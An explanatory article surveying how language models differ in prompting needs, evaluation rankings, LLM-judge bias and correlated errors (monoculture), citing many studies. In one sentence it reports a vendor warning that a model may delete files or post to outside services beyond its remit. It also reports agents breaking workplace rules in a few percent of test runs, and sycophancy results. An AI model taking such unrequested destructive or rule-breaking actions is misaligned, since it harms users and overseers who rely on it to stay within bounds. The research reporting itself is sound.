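| Literalness and initiative | May stop to ask, so add an instruction to finish the task | May only suggest changes if asked to suggest them; Opus 4.6 may need an instruction to ask before risky actions | Be direct and precise |
| Format | Favors lists and tables, so request paragraphs if needed | Separate parts of the prompt with XML tags; Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting | Gives brief answers, so request a chatty tone if needed |
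| Tool use | May delegate too little to subagents | Opus 4.6 may delegate too much | May call too many tools, so set a limit |
| Amount of instruction | Check instruction files for stray or conflicting rules | Prefer general instructions to prescribed steps | Simplify elaborate prompts written for older models |

Some of this advice conflicts. OpenAI suggests telling the model to delegate whenever that could save time or improve quality, but the same instruction could worsen Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to use subagents for simple jobs. Asking for less formatting may improve GPT-6 Astra's answers, but Anthropic warns that a detailed instruction against lists and bold text can remove structure that Claude Fable 5.1's answers need. Giving Opus 4.6 OpenAI's instructions to work more independently could be riskier, because Anthropic warns that this model may delete files or post to outside services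 unless the prompt limits it.

In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, the writer Gwern Branwen gives an anecdote about a user who complained that Claude 4 models couldn't manage even simple copyediting of his blog posts. Branwen found that the user had pasted in an old ChatGPT system prompt, and that the prompt made Claude write almost nothing. The prompt, which Branwen doesn't reproduce, may have pushed for brevity that ChatGPT needed and Claude took too far. A newer ChatGPT model might have reacted the same way, so the prompt's age may explain the failure as much as the switch to another company's model does.

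Models from the same company differ too. Anthropic has separate prompting pages for eight models or pairs of models, and notes that Claude Opus 5 writes longer answers than its predecessors. Advice can go out of date quickly. CodeRabbit found in 2025 that emphatic orders worked well on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic recommends calmer wording for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because orders such as "You MUST use this tool" can make these models use tools too often. The guides are good evidence that prompts need some model-specific parts, but neither they nor CodeRabbit's post establishes a trend toward less portable prompts.

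### Where the guides agree

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now favor stating the goal over prescribing every step. OpenAI warns that old instructions can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that the company tells developers to start over with the smallest prompt that does the job. Anthropic prefers asking the model to think thoroughly over writing out a plan for it. Google recommends simpler prompts for Gemini 3, though its *Thinking prompting guide* still recommends adding explicit steps if the first attempt fails.

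Tursio's prompts grew from a few lines to about a page, but many of the additions describe the required output. The guides mainly advise against unnecessary instructions about how to reach that output, so the growth conflicts with their advice less than it seems to. Even a very capable model has to be told that a company's software needs an empty list instead of "could not find".

Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. It found no measurable loss on its coding tests. This is good evidence that many old instructions had become unnecessary for those tests, but it doesn't show that the shorter prompt would work on another company's model.

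Weaker models may still need the longer version. According to Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, Claude Code still gives Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 the full 2,094-word prompt. A product can therefore keep one harness while varying the amount of instruction by model.

The companies also agree that developers should test prompts on their own tasks. In its migration guide, Google expects most applications to need few prompt changes, but it advises developers to repeat their earlier evaluations because it is hard to predict which applications will need changes. It recommends changing the code first, then running the evaluations, and only then adjusting the prompts, so that developers can more easily tell a software fault from a change in the model's answers.

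### Tools, harnesses and agents

Products that let a model use tools can fail for reasons unrelated to prompt wording, and developers have to fix these problems in code. GPT-6 Astra can call tools through OpenAI's Responses API but not through its older Chat Completions API. Gemini 3 models usually return an empty response if the application sends back a tool result whose name or identifier doesn't match the request. Recent Claude models return an error if the application writes the opening of the model's reply for it.

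A product could also have trouble after switching models if the new model depends on the harness or tool formats it was trained with. The K2 Team tried to guard against such dependence. It might explain the OpenAI models' failures with Verint's XML, but Casey and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

A convincing test would run each of two models in its own harness and in the other's. Suppose model A scores 80 in its own harness and 70 in B's, while model B scores 74 in its own and 76 in A's. A's harness is better for both models, by an average of 6 points. Models score only 4 points higher on average in their own harness, because A gains 10 and B loses 2. A researcher who tested only model A could attribute the whole 10-point difference to training.

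*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that agents can keep most of their behavior when the underlying model changes. The researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the same role description and the same three "memories" of resisting pressure to break rules. Each model then chose what to do in workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields, and chose again after someone challenged its decision. Another language model judged whether the final choice followed the rules.

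Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Gemma's leads of 3.3 percentage points over GLM and 2.5 points over DeepSeek were statistically significant, but the 0.7-point gap between DeepSeek and GLM was not. Repeating the test with the same model changed its score by at most 0.8 points.

The drift in behavior that Kang and colleagues emphasize was small given that the models came from three different companies, but whether it matters depends on the use. GLM broke the rules in 6.2% of runs and Gemma in 2.9%, so replacing Gemma with GLM would roughly double the violations. Asking the agents about their intentions would not have revealed this difference, because all three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run.

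Adding the shared role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no significant difference to the other two models. Without them, Gemma would have had the lowest compliance instead of the highest. A company that developed these instructions on Gemma might therefore expect them to raise GLM's compliance too, but they had almost no effect on it.

The test used multiple-choice decisions instead of real tools, so it can't show whether models depend on their training harness. The format of an agent's memory may matter more than these compliance results suggest. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Goyal and Ray replaced an agent's model and compared four ways of storing its memories. Records with fixed fields transferred reliably, but when the memories were compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy changed by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model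 replaced which. A team that expects to change models could reduce this risk by storing important facts in fixed fields.

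## What model differences mean for evaluation

Companies choosing a new model often compare candidates by giving them the same questions with the same prompt. This can be unfair because each score depends on both how well the model can do the task and how well the prompt suits the model. The prompt's fit can affect the score a lot, as it did for GPT-4.1 on the shapes task.

The scores in this table are invented. They show how the choice of prompt can change a ranking:

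| Model | Common prompt | Own tuned prompt | Average over 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **80** | 82 | 70 |
| B | 74 | **88** | 66 |
| C | 76 | 79 | **75** |

A beats B by 6 points with the common prompt, but B beats A by 6 when each has its own. Let $S_A(p)$ be A's score with the common prompt $p$, let $p_A$ be the prompt tuned for A, and let $g_A=S_A(p_A)-S_A(p)$ be what A loses by using the common prompt. Then

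$$S_A(p)-S_B(p)=\left[S_A(p_A)-S_B(p_B)\right]+(g_B-g_A)$$

In the table, B leads A by 6 points with tuned prompts but trails by 6 with the common prompt, which lowers B's score by 14 points and A's by only 2. C has the lowest score with tuned prompts but the highest average, because its score depends least on the prompt's wording.

The right ranking depends on who will write the prompts. B's 14 points matter a lot to a company whose customers type their own requests, but not to one that would tune its prompt anyway.

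### Three ways to choose the prompts

| Design | Question it answers | How it can be unfair |
|---|---|---|
| One common prompt | Which model does best with this prompt as it stands? | It favors models the prompt suits, often including the one its author developed it on |
| Best prompt for each model | Which model does best after tuning? | It favors models that get more tuning, or a search method that suits them |
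| Average over many prompts | Which model does best when the wording varies? | It favors models that suit the chosen wordings, and it counts wordings nobody would use |

Tuning the prompt to a model is fair only if every model's prompt is tuned. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that giving one encoder model its best prompt and leaving the others with the default changed the leaderboard. A developer could cause this distortion unintentionally by reporting results from the prompt that worked best during development.

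Equal effort doesn't guarantee equal results either, because the search may pick a poor prompt by chance. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) ranked prompts for the same model on different samples of questions and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of prompt pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Even on the more stable of two tests, it was 0.703 for a Qwen model, so about 15% of prompt pairs changed order.

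Averaging scores over many wordings avoids relying on one lucky or unlucky prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) makes small changes to benchmark questions without altering their meaning, then separates the variation in scores due to wording from the variation due to difficulty. Averaging may also reduce the advantage a model gets from having seen a test before. Most models in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) scored lower on paraphrased questions than on the published ones, possibly because the published wording was in their training data or because some paraphrases were less clear.

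### How much rankings change

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) report the largest changes in ranking, in *Optimization before Evaluation*. They tested five unnamed models from 2024 on three public datasets and five internal business ones. After they tuned the instructions separately for each model, the average tau between the old and new rankings was 0.23, so about six in ten pairs of models kept their order, compared with five in ten expected by chance. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, model B led model D by 85.0% to 81.3% before tuning, but D led by 93.0% to 89.7% afterwards.

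These results have some problems. On one public dataset, all five models scored between 94.8% and 97.2% after tuning, so their order means little. One internal dataset was so small that the test included the training questions. The published scores after tuning for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, are identical to those for GSM8K, presumably by mistake. Leaving out those last two datasets raises the average tau to only 0.25. But Sadjoli and colleagues didn't repeat the tuning, so some of the reshuffling might also occur between two runs of the same search.

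*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) found smaller changes. The study tested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, using HELM's standard prompt and four alternatives. When each model used its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks, but OpenAI's o3 Mini still had the best average rank.

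Comparing models with a common prompt can be misleading. On a medical calculation benchmark, o3 Mini beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt. With each model's best prompt, they effectively tied, with Claude at 35.3% and o3 Mini at 34.7%. The standard prompt didn't ask for reasoning, but o3 Mini reasons without being asked.

Asking every model to reason step by step raised the average score across all the benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%. More elaborate prompt searches raised it only to 66.3%, so tuning prompts for each model was hardly necessary to correct the unfairness. Claude also caught up with o3 Mini on the medical benchmark when both were asked to reason step by step. A better common prompt can therefore remove much of the unfairness, at least when the old one left out something that only some models do by default.

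Tuning can change the ranking of more recent models too. In the chess study, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from third to first among the eight models that Lesort and colleagues tuned. It finished only about one percentage point ahead of Muse Spark 1.2, a gap similar to the variation between runs, but it had started more than five points behind.

These rank changes look larger than the score changes behind them. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts that ranged from generic to specific. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Strong models stayed ahead of weak ones, but a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model in the middle several places. Prompt choice therefore matters most for decisions between models of similar quality, which buyers usually find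 hard.

### When the answer checker causes the problem

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the software that marks the answers. On one GSM8K problem, model D correctly worked out that a man had 91 trees left, but ended its answer with the words "after 10 years". The marking program took the last number in the response, 10, and counted the answer as wrong. The tuned prompt included an instruction to put the final answer at the end, so part of D's rise to first place came from getting credit for arithmetic it could already do.

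Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring methods explain much of the prompt sensitivity found in earlier studies. They gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of school science questions, they first scored four open models by which answer option each model gave the highest probability. The average correlation between the models' rankings under different prompts was only 0.30. When they instead had another language model compare each written response with the correct answer, the correlation rose to 0.92.

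The change of method helped less with graduate-level science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. Four models are too few for a precise figure, since swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8. When people checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 of the graduate-level questions, the model was right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12 on only 52% of the questions. So better marking removes a lot of the sensitivity to wording on easy questions, but wording can still affect whether a model gets a hard one right.

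Whether a formatting mistake should count against a model depends on what the model is used for. Such a mistake is weak evidence about mathematical ability, but it matters for a product like Verint's.

### Behaviour under new wording

Tests of cooperation or honesty have a similar problem, because evaluators can try only a few of the situations a model will encounter. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour under some wordings predicts its behaviour under another. Each comparison involves only one model, so "portability" here does not refer to moving a prompt between models.

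They used seven simple economic games, such as dividing money with another player or choosing between lotteries. For each game, they wrote 40 descriptions with different stories but the same choices and payoffs. They then followed these steps for each model:

1. Collect its choices under every description, with varying amounts of money.
2. Fit a simple formula that predicts its choices from the amounts, using only some of the descriptions.
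3. Fit a second formula using only a description left out of step 2.
4. Compare the two formulas' predictions for new choices under that left-out description.

Suppose a model with $10 to share gives away $4 under most descriptions but only $1 when the story is about two employees. The first formula would predict $4 for the employee story, and the second $1. If the model responded only to the payoffs, the two formulas would nearly agree.

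Dong and colleagues measured the disagreement with total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The average for four models was 0.349. It was 0.052 for lotteries but 0.525 for both the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split the money, and the trust game, in which players decide whether to rely on each other.

The distance of 0.349 is an upper limit on the average change in any measure that runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the predicted and actual choices. Most such measures would change less. The distance also ignores how far apart two predictions are, so many small differences can produce a high value.

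Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326, but increased it by 21% in the ultimatum game, where one player can reject the other's offer. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason, scored between 0.049 and 0.129, but the researchers tested it on only the three games where the other models were also most consistent. The four main models were fairly small or old, so current leading models may do better.

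Dong and colleagues argue that a model aligned with someone who cares only about the payoffs would behave the same way under every description. This is correct, but many people care about more than payoffs. Someone might reasonably share more with a colleague than with an anonymous player, and want a model to do the same. A high distance is therefore not always a defect. But when the distance is high, an evaluator who measures a model's generosity with one story shouldn't assume the result holds for other stories.

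A five-day project in 2026 looked for similar effects in alignment tests. The researchers gave 14 models 26 variations of prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They expected rewording to affect more capable models less, and changes of tone to matter more than typing errors, but the data supported neither expectation.

These data were too noisy to rule out either effect. Each test had only two or three original prompts, and each model answered each variation four times. The honesty test therefore had eight responses per variation, each marked honest or dishonest. If a model was dishonest half the time, its score for one variation would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

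Rewording a prompt changed most models' sycophancy scores more than repeating the same prompt did. Models were fairly consistently more sycophantic when a situation was presented as hypothetical, though the researchers warn that they picked this result out of many. The project is a reason to include several wordings in alignment tests, but it doesn't show how many are enough or which kinds matter.

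### Models that grade other models

Evaluators often use a language model to judge open-ended answers because people are slow and expensive. This biases the scores if judges favor models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* using CAPA, a similarity measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance.

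The adjustment removes the agreement that comes from accuracy alone. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on 4. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of those 4, so they would agree on about 65.3 questions in total. If they actually agree on 80, then

$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}=\frac{0.80-0.653}{1-0.653}\approx 0.42$$

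A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probabilities the models give every option instead of just their final choices. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity and accuracy separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

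Language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this is legitimate, because a good judge tends to resemble good models. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's answers as correct and 67% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice questions and the smaller Qwen scored 41%.

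These results are correlations, so they can't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. But it could, even if judges have no preference for a familiar style. A judge with no answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so if it shares a model's mistake, it will mark the mistake as correct. This suggests giving judges the correct answers when they are known. Hua and colleagues did so, and on the school science questions a GPT judge and a Gemini judge agreed to within one percentage point on the accuracy of every model. The Gemini judge marked the Gemini model slightly lower than the GPT judge did.

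Open-ended requests have no answer key, and later tests found that judges still favor answers from their own model families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this for GPT and Claude judges after controlling for quality, but not for Llama or Mistral judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than other judges did. That average includes the judges' own answers, so it doesn't separate favoring their family from favoring themselves.

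Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided that problem by never letting a model judge its own answers. They collected 9,312 judgments on pairs of answers from four families of open models. They also show that a common way to measure this bias is wrong. A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers because they are better, but the measure counts that preference as bias. It makes Qwen look heavily biased, by 16.0 percentage points, and Yi unbiased.

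The better comparison uses different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. By this measure, the judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by amounts ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This result fits the explanation that judges prefer text because it is easy for them to predict, but doesn't prove it.

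Answer order also affected these judges more than family bias did. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the judge's preference in 55.4% of cases, so Awuni and colleagues averaged over both orders to remove this effect.

### Would more varied judges be better?

More varied judges would help if they made different mistakes. If they only had different tastes, each would be biased in its own way. Suppose models A and B write equally good answers, and a judge from each model's family prefers that model's answer 58% of the time. Averaging the two judges gives the correct result, a tie. But if both judges believe the same false claim, adding the second judge won't correct the error.

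Models used as judges differ in how much they favor an answer because of its position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this bias in 21 judges. It was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for a small Qwen model. Two judges from the same developer can therefore differ more than two from different developers.

Mistakes vary much less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between the errors of $k$ judges is $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

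$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to five. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, reported a more favorable result. Its panel of 21 model-prompt combinations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helps more than giving an existing judge a new prompt, but even judges from different families share many mistakes.

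The choice of judges can also decide close contests. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Including one judge from each competing family is a sensible precaution, although it can't correct errors that all the judges share.

A judge model's rankings also depend on how its prompt is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested five wordings of the same instructions to a judge ranking four models on a reading test. The rankings agreed only weakly (tau = 0.18), and one Qwen model ranged from first to last. Evaluators who replace a judge but keep its prompt may therefore mistake a poor fit between the new judge and the old prompt for a real difference in judgment.

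If models' styles continue to diverge while the content of their answers converges, judging could get worse in two ways. Their own family's style would be more distinctive and familiar to judges, and judges would share more mistakes about content. None of these studies tests this. Awuni and colleagues found that similarity in embeddings didn't predict which answers a judge preferred, but embeddings are a poor measure of style. A direct test would rewrite each answer in another family's style without changing its content, then check whether the judges' preferences changed.

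## Shared errors and the risk of monoculture

A judge can't correct a mistake it shares with the model it is judging. The same problem arises on a larger scale when many companies rely on models that fail on the same cases. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Later researchers extend the term to separately trained models that behave alike.

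The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field holds the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without any such shock.

### A better algorithm with worse results

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

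Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order, by a factor of 0.5 per pair for the firms' own evaluators and 0.46 for the slightly more accurate algorithm. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
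| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.18 | 6.38 |
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.14 | 6.21 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each averages 6.18, compared with 6.21 if neither does. When both firms use the same ranking, the firm that hires second takes the next name on a list that may be wrong, whereas its own evaluator would give it an independent opinion. The best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own evaluator, which gives an average of 6.26.

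The loss in this example is tiny, and such losses have a general limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that if each firm chooses its best source of advice given what the others do, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable. This holds for any number of firms and sources, provided that each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate that condition without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. The serious danger is therefore advice that is systematically wrong about some candidates, so it matters a great deal whether different models are wrong about the same ones.

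### Different style, same mistake

Suppose a patient asks two models whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answers in a sentence and the other uses headings and offers more help at the end, but both wrongly say yes. The difference in style doesn't protect the patient, and it may even do harm by making the answers look like independent confirmation of each other.

Similarity between open-ended responses is also a poor guide to shared mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After they accounted for ability, the embedding distance between two models' responses had almost no correlation with their shared errors (−0.02).

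A measure based on file compression did slightly better. If one response compresses to 400 bytes, another to 500 and the two joined to 700, their distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. Responses with many patterns in common score lower, because the compressor can reuse patterns from the first response when it compresses the second. Tieman and Markou also removed the part of the distance due only to which characters the responses contained. The correlation with shared errors was −0.15, so models that put text together differently shared somewhat fewer mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs of models to 0.086 for the most distant.

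Models built in different ways probably differ in both their writing and their mistakes, but that doesn't mean a different style protects against shared mistakes. Telling a model to stop using headings would change its measured distance from the others but not the information it learned in training.

### Wrong answers across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied shared mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used existing answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

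On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among those options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

More accurate models share more of their errors. According to Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. The figure rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Being from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, being from the same company adds 7 points, and the same increase in accuracy adds 5. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

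Names can also be misleading when models from different companies share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

They also simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview ($0.75^{20}$). When firms used up to 20 different models, about 20% of applicants still got none. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because the applicants may have been poor candidates for the job.

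Other results of the simulation are less worrying. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the best people when each used the newest model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. The newest models' greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Monoculture mainly hurt applicants whom every firm rejected. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

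### Forecasts and the problem of a shared outcome

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

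The models may have seen some of the answers in training, since some questions were settled as early as 2019. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. Without them, the average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. This check misses questions whose answer only one or two of the models had seen, so some of those may remain in the set.

A more basic problem is that both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and have nothing in common. Their forecasts vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the questions turn out yes. When the answer is yes, both forecasts are usually too low, and when it is no, both are usually too high. If $o$ is the outcome and $p$ a forecast, the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is

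$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(o)}{\operatorname{Var}(o)+\operatorname{Var}(p)}=\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04}\approx 0.86$$

That is higher than any of Spiro's three figures, although these forecasters share no bias. So the correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 don't by themselves show that the models think alike. Spiro compares them with values of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need human errors on the same questions, calculated in the same way. A simple correction would be to calculate the correlation separately for questions that turned out yes and those that turned out no, which would give zero for both groups in the example.

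Spiro's data contain better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus community's forecasts did not move measurably towards the models' forecasts once Spiro accounted for movement towards the truth. The test would have detected an effect of the estimated size only 23% of the time, so it is weak evidence either way. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts.

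### Hard questions can look like monoculture

Kim and colleagues' baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely, and they acknowledge that some questions are harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much this matters.

Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions (0.2 × 0.2). But suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model gets 60% of the hard half right, independently of the other. Then both are wrong on 16% of the hard questions, or 8% of all questions. That is twice the rate expected if errors were independent across all questions, and it gives an error correlation of 0.25, even though the models' errors on the hard questions are independent.

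Jo and colleagues tested this on larger versions of the same two datasets. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which gives each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty setting $d_i$:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is right on question } i)=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

$\Phi$ turns any number into a probability, $a_i$ sets how strongly ability affects the result, and a higher $d_i$ means an easier question. Because the data are multiple-choice, they fitted $a_i$ and $d_i$ for every answer option, so the statistical model can also capture a wrong option that tempts nearly everyone. They then measured the agreement that the baseline didn't explain. When the baseline included only ability, the language models' errors looked strongly correlated. Adding difficulty made the correlations much smaller, and some became slightly negative.

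Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows why this result doesn't refute the claim of monoculture. When they fitted the baseline using only OpenAI's models, those models appeared almost independent of one another, which is implausible given how much they probably share. Without other models for comparison, a question that they all got wrong counted as very hard. After the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared.

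Comparing models can't distinguish a blind spot they all share from a hard question. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For HELM, they can't tell whether the models are nearly independent or too similar to reveal their dependence. But the Hugging Face models form two clusters that seem to reflect who built them, which is evidence of some real monoculture.

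More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which response was better in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty across a group of six leading models, the average correlation was still 0.47. But they measured difficulty by how well smaller open models did, and those models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models' errors. The adjustment may therefore have missed most of what makes an item hard for the leading models.

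The right baseline depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether training has made models needlessly alike should allow for difficulty, because even very different systems would struggle with hard questions. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first should count every shared error, because the check has failed if both models miss the same rare diagnosis, whether the case was hard or the developers used the same data. The remedy still depends on the cause, since another developer's model might catch errors that come from shared training, but a hard case needs better information or a specialist.

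### How many independent opinions?

The formula that Kohli used to count a panel's independent votes comes from the variance of an average. Suppose $N$ models' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]$$

With $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent models, it would be $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

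$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Ten models with a correlation of 0.70 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4 independent models. At 0.40 they count as about 2.2. As $N$ grows, the number approaches $1/\rho$ and can't exceed it:

| Error correlation | 3 models | 10 models | Any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
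| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Three models with a correlation of 0.40 are therefore more useful than any number with a correlation of 0.70. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for combined answers, whose error rate need not fall to zero as more equally correlated models are added.

The effective number measures how much random error averaging removes. It doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right or capture a bias like the three forecasters' tendency towards "yes", which averaging can't remove even when the remaining errors are independent.

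### What preference training does to copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to groups of trading agents. Ten copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 bet on which of two answers to a TruthfulQA question was correct. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, and the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%. Increasing the number of copies to 40 didn't help.

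To find the cause, Begin and colleagues compared Tülu 3 checkpoints on the same kind of question:

| Checkpoint | Correlation between copies | Accuracy of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, after SFT | 0.56 | 64.4% |
| 8 billion, after DPO | 0.80 | 66.7% |
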